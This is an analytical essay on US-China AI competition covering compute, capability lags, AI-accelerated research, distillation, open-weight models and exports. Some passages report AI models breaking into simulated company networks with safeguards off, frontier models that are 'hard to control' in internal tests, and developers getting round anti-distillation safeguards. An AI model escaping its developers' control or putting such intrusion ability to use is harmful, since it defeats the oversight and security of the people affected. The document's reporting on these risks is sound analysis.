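Nobody has yet shown which institutions would close a diffusion deficit. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen of the University of California, Irvine, warn that it is easy to call a country's training system effective because the technology spread, and then to credit the training system for the spread. In his reply in Drezner and colleagues, Ding concedes that he has not specified in advance what an effective system looks like. He suggests that decentralised systems may respond better when industry needs new skills. He recommends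 that the United States support AI courses at community colleges and set up centres that help small businesses adopt new tools.

### Access to models built elsewhere

History supports the premise that followers can use other countries' inventions. Ding cites an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries comes from knowledge from abroad. This suggests that South Korea could gain a great deal from AI without building a leading model. However, access to a closed AI model is easier to withdraw than knowledge that spreads through books, trade and migration. How soon followers get equally good models of their own depends on chips, money and what the leading laboratories publish, and Ding's historical cases offer little guidance on any of these.

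### AI that can do whole jobs

Factories had to change before electricity made them much more productive. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts, which saved little. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the flow of work. This took decades, which is a major reason to expect a long delay with AI as well.

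Firms may need less reorganisation to use AI that can do a whole job. Suppose a wholesaler employs ten people to match invoices with deliveries, email suppliers about errors and approve payments. An AI agent that can use the same email and accounting programs could take over one of these posts much as a new employee would, without the company having to redesign the department. AI could also do some of the preparatory work, such as cleaning up old records and connecting incompatible systems, so firms would need fewer of the engineers whom Ding considers essential. Wei and Solingen raise a version of this objection when they ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers at an accelerating rate and can copy itself. Ding does not answer their question in his reply to the reviewers.

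If the objection is right, better models increase use as well as savings, so the model leader in the example would not stay at 0.3 for long.

Defenders of Ding's theory can answer that even a very capable agent needs digital records. If the wholesaler's drivers still bring back paper delivery notes, somebody has to digitise them. The company must also decide which payments the agent may approve and who is responsible when it makes a mistake. In areas such as lending and hiring, the law may require human supervision, as South Korea's does. Many jobs in a manufacturing economy also involve physical work, which an office agent cannot do.

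Another reply is that easier adoption would help every country with access to a good model. If agents need no special skills or institutions, a country that lags in using AI could catch up within a few years. Skills would then matter less than Ding thinks, but a head start in applying AI would matter less too. Access to the best models would matter more, and so would the supply of chips, because every agent needs computing capacity.

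Which firms adopt agents over the next few years, and how quickly, should help to settle this disagreement. If companies with poorly kept records and little software adopt them as quickly as well-equipped ones, Ding's premise about skills and institutions will be hard to defend. If adoption stays concentrated in companies that already use cloud services and have their own engineers, AI will be following the earlier pattern, even if it spreads faster than electricity did.

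## The argument that the strongest models decide the competition

The opposing argument gives the advantage to the country with the most capable models, even if another country uses AI more widely. It has four premises:

1. More compute produces more capable models.
2. The leading country can keep its lead.
3. AI that speeds up AI research may widen that lead.
4. Greater capability brings economic and military advantages that wide use of weaker models cannot match.

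The argument could survive without the claim about AI research, which only makes the lead larger, but it needs the other three.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* uses the premise about compute to explain American chip controls, which it describes as aimed at advanced AI rather than semiconductors as such. OpenAI needed roughly 25,000 graphics processors to train GPT-4, and the paper cites experts who think the number could reach millions by 2030.

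### The gap in compute

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres from satellite images and public records. Cottier and Bye, who work with the AI research group Epoch AI, counted the cooling units at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The type and size of the units show how much heat a building can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can draw. For the four buildings with dense cooling, this came to 286 megawatts.

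They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips would fill the buildings. One building is not yet running. The other three hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of its 910B chips. Each 910C performs about 0.76 times as well as an Nvidia H100, the usual unit for such comparisons, so the Horinger campus has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2.

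China has too few chips for the gap between single sites to be explained just by its spreading them over more places. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Together they would equal about 690,000 H100s, or roughly three-fifths of Colossus 2. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia this year. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that demand in China already exceeds what Huawei can make and that the company shelved plans in September to sell its AI chips worldwide.

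The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, it would still produce only about 11% of Nvidia's output. China has plenty of electricity, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that this could help it narrow the gap. Cheap power makes it easier to run inefficient chips, but it doesn't make up for a shortage of chips.

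Chinese developers have had more compute than these figures suggest, because many rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Moonshot AI got most of its Nvidia capacity this way and relied on it to train its Kimi K3 model, according to Parekh (2026), in *China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, a newsletter that summarises reporting by The Information. A US rule that came into force on 19 November 2026 requires licences for much of this business. Alibaba has warned that the rule could affect its data centre plans abroad, according to Chan Ho-him (2026) of the Associated Press, in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

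The new rule will test how much compute matters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot who say that the company's usual six-month gap between major models could grow to a year or more if it lost all overseas access. In the longer term, the rule may have the opposite effect because it gives Beijing another reason to speed up its own chip industry, as experts told AFP in *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026).

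### The gap in capability

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days each open-weight model trailed the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best public model overall, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

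This is a rough measure of China's lag, since the leading open-weight model is Chinese. It could overstate the lag if a Chinese company offers a stronger closed model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, which reflects what American companies choose to publish more than what they can build.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, about twice as long. Other measurements fall between those two figures or above them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private.

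| What the test covers | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General ability, Raschka, December 2026 | About 3 months |
| General ability, Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of task, Mozilla | About 4.4 months |
| Hacking, AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

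Raschka and Epoch AI get different results partly because they measure different things. A model can be close to the frontier in general ability but further behind in hacking. Raschka and Epoch AI also tested different models. Epoch AI published its result in mid-October, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on its hacking index, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November. Kimi was only 64 days behind then, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

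The lag also depends on the test, and is about twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. This may be because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, which would make the followers look closer on public tests than they are. If so, three months is probably a low estimate.

All of these measurements start from the day a closed model became public. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 running internally two months before its release, Kimi was about five months behind. Chinese laboratories also finish models before releasing them, which offsets some of this difference. Accounting for both delays still probably makes the American lead larger, because OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly hold models far more powerful than their public ones.

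The measurements support the premise that America can keep its lead, at least for now. Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag at around three months in October 2025 and at four months for the period since January 2026. But America leads by only a few months despite having far more compute. One reason is that Chinese developers get more out of each chip. Z.ai says that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion.

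### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

If AI systems can do AI research, a country with better models could use them to build the next generation sooner. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users.

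These rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and people tend to delegate what they expect an agent to manage. Research also has steps that no agent can shorten, such as waiting for a large training run to finish. OpenAI also warned in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that its overall progress would probably be slower than the growth in these measures. It is still aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

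The evaluation organisation METR tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic. According to the summary of its findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the difference. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra, 2026).

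*Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) notes two reasons for caution. Anthropic did not allow METR to publish some important data, and it stood to gain from an impression of rapid progress because it was about to sell shares to the public.

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work in October. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the lab saw no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the company's usual trend, but Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment, which supports the premise about compute.

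A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains in an interview reported by The News International (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements could both be true if AI is doing a large share of the work but each further improvement takes more work than the last, leaving the pace unchanged. The October report is better evidence about the pace because it rests on Google's measurements.

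*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares popular forecasts of the longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time with internal data from OpenAI and Google. Extrapolations from benchmark scores predict tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's agents manage in practice and 41 times as long as Google's do.

Even a real speed-up widens a country's lead only if its rivals do not get one too. Suppose a follower is three months behind when the leader doubles its speed, and the follower's speed stays the same. After a year, the leader has made 24 months of progress at the old rate and the follower has made 12. The leader is then 15 months ahead at the old rate, and the follower has reached a level that the leader passed seven and a half months earlier.

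If Anthropic had doubled its speed in October 2025 and Chinese developers had continued at their old pace, a lag of three months would have grown to about eight by December 2026. Even at the low end of METR's range, it would have passed five months, but Raschka found a lag of three months. Chinese developers must therefore have sped up as well, unless Anthropic's gain is smaller than METR thinks or most of it is in models the public has not seen.

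Compute could determine how long followers keep pace. Agents and the experiments they design both need chips. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users at OpenAI run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents. A laboratory short of chips has to choose between running more agents and training a bigger model.

### Which results became a national advantage

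AI solved many famous mathematical problems in 2026, and nearly all the benefit was public. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published on the forum LessWrong in December, djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

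That month OpenAI also published a faster way to multiply very large matrices, and outside researchers have since proved the result independently, according to Andreas Maier's November article. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying matrices. If engineers can make the method practical at the sizes they use, it will help every country, and may help those short of chips the most.

The companies chose to publish these results. A company or government that kept such a method secret could have used it alone for a while, though probably not for long if rivals had models almost as good.

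Cybersecurity offers better evidence for the premise, because an attack can lose its value once the victim knows about it. In July Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found a flaw in HAWK, a candidate for a new US digital signature standard, that effectively halved the strength of its keys. Anthropic published the attack in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), and HAWK's designers withdrew the candidate the next day. HAWK was not yet in use, so the discovery protected everyone who might have relied on it. An intelligence agency that found a similar flaw in a system already in use might have kept it secret and read other countries' messages.

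Defensive work in one country also benefits others. In October the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, fixed two critical flaws that researchers had found with help from OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Chinese websites could install the fix as easily as American ones.

The ability to break into networks is different, because a model's owner can use it without publishing anything. On 1 December AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. A real attack would be harder, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders,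 and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But a government with such a model could try many networks cheaply.

This is the clearest example of a capability that could give one country an advantage over another. The US government is well placed to use it because it has already arranged early access to strong models for its security agencies. Whether those agencies have benefited in practice is secret.

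At least one Chinese model also has offensive cyber capabilities. Epoch AI found in October that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

Economic advantages are easier to see in company accounts than in national statistics. Rhodium Group estimates that seven leading Chinese AI companies have annualised revenue of $10.7 billion, about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Customers evidently pay a great deal for the best models, and this revenue helps pay for more compute. It does not show that American businesses have become more productive than Chinese ones, and JPMorganChase had found no such gains across the US economy by May.

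### Distillation

One objection to the argument is that followers can copy the leader. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This saves the follower much of the cost of working out how to produce good answers.

OpenAI and Anthropic began to police distillation much more aggressively in September 2026. According to Parekh, Chinese researchers believe that the companies' newest models leave a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. One person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that better safeguards have helped to delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which the company had planned to release in November. Moonshot has reportedly got around the safeguards by distilling Google and Meta models instead (Constantin, 2026). An effective block would therefore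 need all the leading developers to take part.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes these safeguards and the chip rules together as a severe threat to Chinese developers. The most useful estimate of distillation's value comes from DeepSeek. Parekh, citing The Information, reports that in internal discussions in October, DeepSeek's researchers thought losing distillation completely could widen the gap with the best American models from between three and six months to nine months.

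That is a large effect, but it also means that the researchers expected to stay within a year of the frontier without copying. Distillation can bring a follower close to an existing model, but it cannot by itself produce a better one, so a country that depended on it would always remain behind.

### A lead of a few months

Another objection is that a lead of three to seven months is too short to use. This is probably right for most of the economy. If a factory needs two years to reorganise around AI, and a foreign rival starts three months later with an equally good model, the rival will finish about three months later. A three-month lead is small compared with the differences in skills, records and software that Ding considers decisive.

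The usual reply is that each better model renews the lead. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". On this view, American companies get a new three-month head start each time a better model makes a new kind of work possible, and they can charge high prices until competitors catch up.

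This reply is more convincing for the American companies than for the United States as a whole. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models abroad, so a South Korean shipbuilder can often start using a new model on the same day as an American shipbuilder. To turn the lead in models into a national business advantage, Washington would have to restrict foreign access, as it briefly did in June 2026. That would cost American developers some of the revenue that pays for their lead.

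A lead of a few months matters much more in hacking, where an attack takes hours or days. It could matter most if AI research sped up so much that a small lead grew before anyone could close it.

A separate argument, based on computing power, does not depend on the length of the lead. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) accepted that Chinese models would soon match American ones but argued that America would keep its advantage because it owns far more and better chips. A country with ten times the chips can run ten times as many copies of an equally good model, so chips help with wide use as well as with building the strongest models. The Council on Foreign Relations applied this reasoning to export controls in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, warning that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until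 at least 2028.

### Models that their developers hold back

A model brings its country little benefit if its developer is afraid to release it. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees of both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. The models have been hard to control in internal tests, and staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

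If this continues, American hospitals, banks and factories will not benefit from the most capable American models. Chinese developers would meanwhile keep improving their open-weight models, and within months one of those models could be the best available to ordinary companies anywhere. The United States would then lose customers to Chinese models even though its own were stronger.

Defenders of the argument can reply that a developer can use a model without selling it. On 16 October, an internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's fast algorithm for 3-SAT with no human input, and the company then published the result. Internal models can also help build their successors, and a government could give its security agencies access to them. Rivals need to query a model to distil it, so holding one back may lengthen its developer's lead.

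However, this reply assumes that the company can control the model well enough to use it. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If a laboratory cannot trust a model with its own code and computers, it cannot safely use the model to speed up research, and the lead has no practical use until someone solves the safety problem.

Chinese developers will face the same decision when they reach the same level, and they cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. Uren (2026), in a cybersecurity newsletter carried by Lawfare, argues that advances in open-weight models have already made the debate about restricting Anthropic's Mythos moot. That goes too far if the lag in hacking skills is still six to seven months. In that case, an American company that holds back a dangerous model gives defenders about that long to repair their systems before anyone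 can download an equally capable one, and longer if the company had the model well before its rivals knew what it could do.

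## Low-cost open models and foreign markets

China's leading developers publish the weights of their models, which helps Chinese AI spread quickly at home and abroad but also means they give away a product that American companies sell.

### Why Chinese developers publish their models

In RAND's sample of AI developers, similar shares of Chinese and American companies had released an open-weight model, about 17% and 15%, according to 文化纵横. The countries differ mainly in whether their leading companies publish the weights of their flagship models. At the end of April 2026, six Chinese and three American companies were the largest suppliers on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to hundreds of models. All six Chinese companies published their flagship models' weights, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not.

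A popular free model advertises a new company. Luong describes how Moonshot AI and MiniMax used such models to attract staff, investors and customers. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its shares doubled on the first day. A larger company such as Alibaba can give away the model and charge for the cloud services that run it. Policy Circle's *China's AI strategy is built for the world beyond America* compares this with Android, the free phone software that gave Google commercial power in other markets. Chinese developers also lose less income at home by releasing their models for free, because Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for software.

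The Chinese government supported open software long before it supported open AI. In the early 2000s the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched Red Flag Linux, a free operating system meant to replace Microsoft Windows, because officials did not want to depend on an American supplier. Open models also suit AI Plus because a small manufacturer can adapt one to its own machines without a licence fee and keep its production records on its own computers. Li Lecheng, the industry minister, said in March that open models had made AI cheaper and easier to adopt, according to Xinhua's *China's AI ecosystem leads global adoption, powers innovation drive* (2026).

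### The two loops

Luong's March 2026 paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes two loops that could turn wide use into better technology. One of them runs through software:

1. A laboratory publishes a capable model.
2. Other developers download it and adapt it to new tasks.
3. They publish their versions and methods.
4. Laboratories build on this work to make a better model, which attracts more developers.

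DeepSeek adapted one of Alibaba's Qwen models and said the result could outperform OpenAI's o1-mini. ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, adapted another Qwen model to write video captions. This small, specialised model was the most downloaded on Hugging Face in late 2025.

The other loop runs through factories, warehouses and machines:

1. A factory adapts a small open model to one task, such as spotting defects.
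2. Daily use produces data that nobody could collect from the internet.
3. Engineers use the data to improve the model.
4. The factory gives the better model harder tasks, which produce more useful data.

Small models connect the loops because developers can make them cheaply from open models and factories can run them on ordinary equipment. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who found that small models could do most of the routine steps in an AI agent's work at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of frontier models. Small models do not need the best chips, so American chip controls do little to slow their use in this kind of work.

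Good evidence supports the software loop, but its benefits are not limited to China. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service chatbots, and American laboratories can study any method a Chinese laboratory publishes.

The industrial loop is more speculative. Luong's example is a Guangdong factory where AI and high-definition cameras cut equipment repair rates by 20% and save more than 1 million yuan a year. This is evidence that AI saved one factory money, but not that the factory's data improved a model anywhere else. Manufacturers have reasons to keep such data from competitors, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has described China's high-quality data as "fragmented and scattered". Unless firms share data with one another or with a common supplier, each loop will help only one company.

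### Visits, tokens and downloads

Three common measures of foreign reach give very different impressions of who is ahead.

*U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a RAND report (Wang and Siler-Evans 2026), counted visits to the websites of major American and Chinese chatbots across 135 countries. The Chinese share rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. By August, American models again had about 93% of visits. Chinese models had passed 20% in 11 countries, and their gains were largest in developing countries and those with close ties to China. In December 2025, ChatGPT had nearly 13 times as many visits as DeepSeek, according to the rankings that Luong uses.

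OpenRouter measures model usage by counting input and output tokens. In late 2024, American models accounted for 85% to 90% of the tokens used by the platform's top seven models, and Chinese models for almost none. By April 2026, the two countries' shares were roughly equal. Chinese models have led every week since the end of that month, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

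| Measure | Whose behaviour it captures | Earlier figure | Most recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits | People who open a chatbot in a browser | 93% to American models, August 2025 | ChatGPT 5.7 billion, DeepSeek 451 million, December 2025 |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | Developers who reach models through an intermediary | Rough parity, April 2026 | Chinese models 111 trillion, American models 19 trillion, week to 22 November 2026 |
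| Downloads from Hugging Face | Developers who run or adapt models themselves | Chinese total passed the American total, August 2025 | Seven of the ten most downloaded models were Chinese, November to December 2025 |

The November totals appear to cover only the nine most used models, six of them Chinese. Those nine handled about 130 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, so the Chinese share of all traffic could be 53% or more.

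OpenRouter's data also leave out most of the market, including developers who buy directly from OpenAI or through a large cloud company and people who use a chatbot's app or website. Its users tend to be technically skilled and careful about cost, which favours cheap models. The Chinese lead on the platform extends to US companies, which used Chinese models for about 60% of their tokens in July, up from less than 10% a year earlier, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026).

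Download counts are the hardest figures to interpret, because a company may download a model once and use it to answer millions of questions, or download it and never use it. Developers had downloaded Qwen models more than a billion times by August 2026, according to *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026). This shows that Qwen is a very popular starting point for developers, but it doesn't measure how much the models are used.

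The three measures are compatible because most people who want a chatbot visit an American one, while developers who build their own products increasingly choose Chinese models.

### The price of one job

Suppose a retailer uses a model to answer a million customer questions a month. Each question takes 1,500 tokens, including the instructions and order records sent with it, and each answer takes 500. The total is 2 billion tokens a month, three-quarters of them input.

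In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. The January prices in the table are averages for the same mix of input and output. The August prices, from Minevich, are for input only.

| Model and date | Price per million tokens | Monthly cost to the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, January | $4.81 | $9,620 for the whole job |
| Kimi K2.5, January | $1.20 | $2,400 for the whole job |
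| GPT-5.5, August | $5.00 | $7,500 for input |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, August | $0.14 | $210 for input |

The January comparison is fairer because the two models were about equally capable, whereas V4 Flash is DeepSeek's economy model. DeepSeek's stronger V4-Pro cost about a twelfth as much as GPT-5.5, which Minevich considers comparable on benchmarks. OpenAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek have all released newer models since, so the price ratios are a better guide than the exact prices.

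Even a fourfold difference in price may not decide the retailer's choice. At January prices, Kimi saves $7,220 a month. If staff have to handle each question the model gets wrong, at a cost of $3 each, about 2,400 extra mistakes, or 0.24% of the questions, would cancel the saving. A slightly more reliable model can therefore be worth four times the price when mistakes are expensive. For work where mistakes cost little, such as sorting product reviews, the cheaper model will usually be the better choice.

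### Use and income

OpenRouter's spending figures fit this pattern. According to Minevich, Anthropic's models accounted for about 12% of the platform's tokens but roughly half of all spending. Customers therefore paid, on average, about seven times as much per token for Anthropic's models as for the others.

Over the past year, Chinese models have gone from a small share of OpenRouter's traffic to most of it, but their developers have not gained a similar share of the world's AI revenue. Rhodium Group estimates that seven leading Chinese AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

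Low prices and open weights both limit what Chinese developers earn from their models. In May 2026, Xiaomi, which also makes phones and cars, cut the price of using its MiMo models by up to 99%. When a Chinese model's weights are open, an American cloud company can host it and charge customers for running it without paying the developer, if the licence allows. Chinese developers can still benefit from a better reputation and from other people's improvements to their models, but neither directly brings in money for chips.

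### The American response

The main US response is to promote exports of complete AI systems. The American AI Exports Program invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a "full stack", from chips and data storage to models, security and applications. The government promotes the packages it selects. It also gives them priority in export licence reviews and easier access to federal credit, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). A Federal Register notice says companies can apply without a particular buyer in mind, because American officials will present the packages abroad as a menu.

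On 16 November 2026 the department named the first 33 packages. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has also replaced "AI" in the programme's name with "SI", for "Super Intelligence". Salesforce, a business software company, leads one group, which offers AI agents that run on its own models and on other companies'. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support for single deals without offering the full stack.

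In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could approve deals that companies would make anyway. The best test would be whether a supported package wins a customer who would otherwise have chosen a Chinese supplier. The packages are only a few weeks old, so it is too early to tell.

American chip export policy also affects these customers. In November the Commerce Department announced an agreement with Qatar that allows exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). That month it also began to require licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a risk that they will end up in China. The rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced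 Semiconductors* (2026), exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian company can, which may strengthen the feeling that using American AI creates dependence.

American open-weight models could meet that concern more directly, but few leading companies want to give away their best work. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, its first since GPT-2, after Sam Altman said the company had been "on the wrong side of history". Nvidia, which profits from chip sales whichever model customers run, released Nemotron 3 in March 2026. But Meta, once the leading American supplier of open models, withheld the strongest version of Llama 4 and, according to reports in late 2025, planned to make its next flagship model closed, partly because Chinese laboratories had learned from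 Llama.

*Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) calls on Washington to support open models more strongly and give companies incentives to license them generously. The incentives would have to be large to persuade OpenAI or Anthropic, because releasing a flagship model openly would risk the revenue that funds the next one.

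### South Korea's full-stack exports

South Korea also wants to sell complete systems. In November 2025 it agreed to join Stargate UAE, a cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea and UAE to Jointly Pursue 'UAE Stargate Project' and More* described this as the first strategic expansion abroad of AI abilities the country had built at home. In February 2026 the government made a full-stack export strategy part of its national AI plan, according to The Financial News (2026).

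A joint government-industry group is now looking for customers in the Middle East, South-East Asia and South America. Cho Joon-hee, head of the Korean AI and software industry association, expects the group's first results in the first half of 2027 (이, 2026, *조준희 KOSA 회장 "K-AI 풀스택 수출, 내년 상반기 성과 낼 것"*).

The sales pitch is aimed at countries that fear depending on big technology companies. Park Yun-kyu, the head of South Korea's IT industry promotion agency, calls his plan a "K-AI Silk Road" and wants development banks and global funds to help finance it. 최 (2026) reports in *박윤규 원장 "K-AI 실크로드 개척할 때⋯해외서 한국 AI 관심 늘어"* that Park also thinks it is time to move beyond spending astronomical sums on giant models. This position is awkward for a government agency because the science ministry is preparing to fund such a model.

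Models are the weakest part of South Korea's AI export package, because a foreign ministry can download a stronger Chinese one for free. Korean companies have more to offer in memory chips and knowledge of how factories work. A Korean supplier could combine these with whichever model suits the customer, including a Chinese one. This would probably sell better than an all-Korean package, but it would do little to bring Korean models the foreign users the government hopes for.

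### What buyers weigh

Price hardly matters to most chatbot users, since nearly every developer offers a free version. Wang and Siler-Evans also doubt that diplomacy influences these users much, although it may affect deals between governments. Chinese models now support about as many languages as American ones, so the American lead in visits no longer comes from language and probably owes more to habit and reputation.

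Businesses that process a lot of text care more about price, but many can use models from more than one country. Siemens works with both American and Chinese models. Minevich, an investor, advises companies to send their hardest and most tightly regulated work to frontier models and the rest to cheaper open ones.

Governments and regulated businesses also have to consider trust. Customers of a closed American model depend on continued access, which Anthropic's foreign customers temporarily lost in June 2026. Using a Chinese model on its developer's servers exposes data to a company under Chinese law. Downloading an open model avoids both problems, as long as the buyer has the chips and engineers to run it. Singapore has used Qwen as a base for its national AI programme.

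A downloaded model can still have faults from its training. China requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and in tests DeepSeek's models have evaded questions about Tiananmen Square and Taiwan or repeated official positions. Developers can retrain a model to answer such questions. But Policy Circle warns that less obvious distortions may survive retraining, since companies that publish weights usually keep the training data private. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has also found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to cyber risks than comparable American ones.

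These concerns matter much more for a model used to teach history or in a tax office than for one used to read part numbers. Buyers can test for some of them, so a rule based on the task and on where the model runs would be more useful than one based only on the developer's nationality.

### Whether early adoption locks customers in

Many people who warn about Chinese open models assume that today's users will find it hard to switch to other models. Minevich argues that developers build their tools around the models they download, and that this is how Linux came to dominate servers and Android came to dominate phones. Luong thinks that Chinese models could become basic infrastructure for AI development worldwide.

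Minevich's article also contains the best counterexample to the claim that early adoption locks developers in. Meta's Llama was the leading open-weight family in 2023 and 2024, with a large community of developers, but by August 2026 it handled less than 1% of OpenRouter's traffic.

Users have been able to leave Chinese models as easily as they adopted them. The Chinese share of OpenRouter's leading models reached about 25% in the first half of 2025, fell when American companies released new models, and rose again in early 2026. The rankings of individual developers change even faster. Xiaomi had the most used model in July, was in third place in the week to 11 October (Chu, 2026, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*), and had dropped out of the top four by late November.

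Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* explains that developers using OpenRouter can change models without rewriting their applications. This makes switching unusually easy, so OpenRouter's users are the least likely to be locked in. But a company that has adapted a model to its own records must repeat that work on a new one and test the result. If this cost the retailer $50,000, a saving of $7,220 a month would take about seven months to cover it. An even better model might be available by then, so the retailer could reasonably keep its current one. A hospital that needs a regulator's approval for each change has more reason not to switch.

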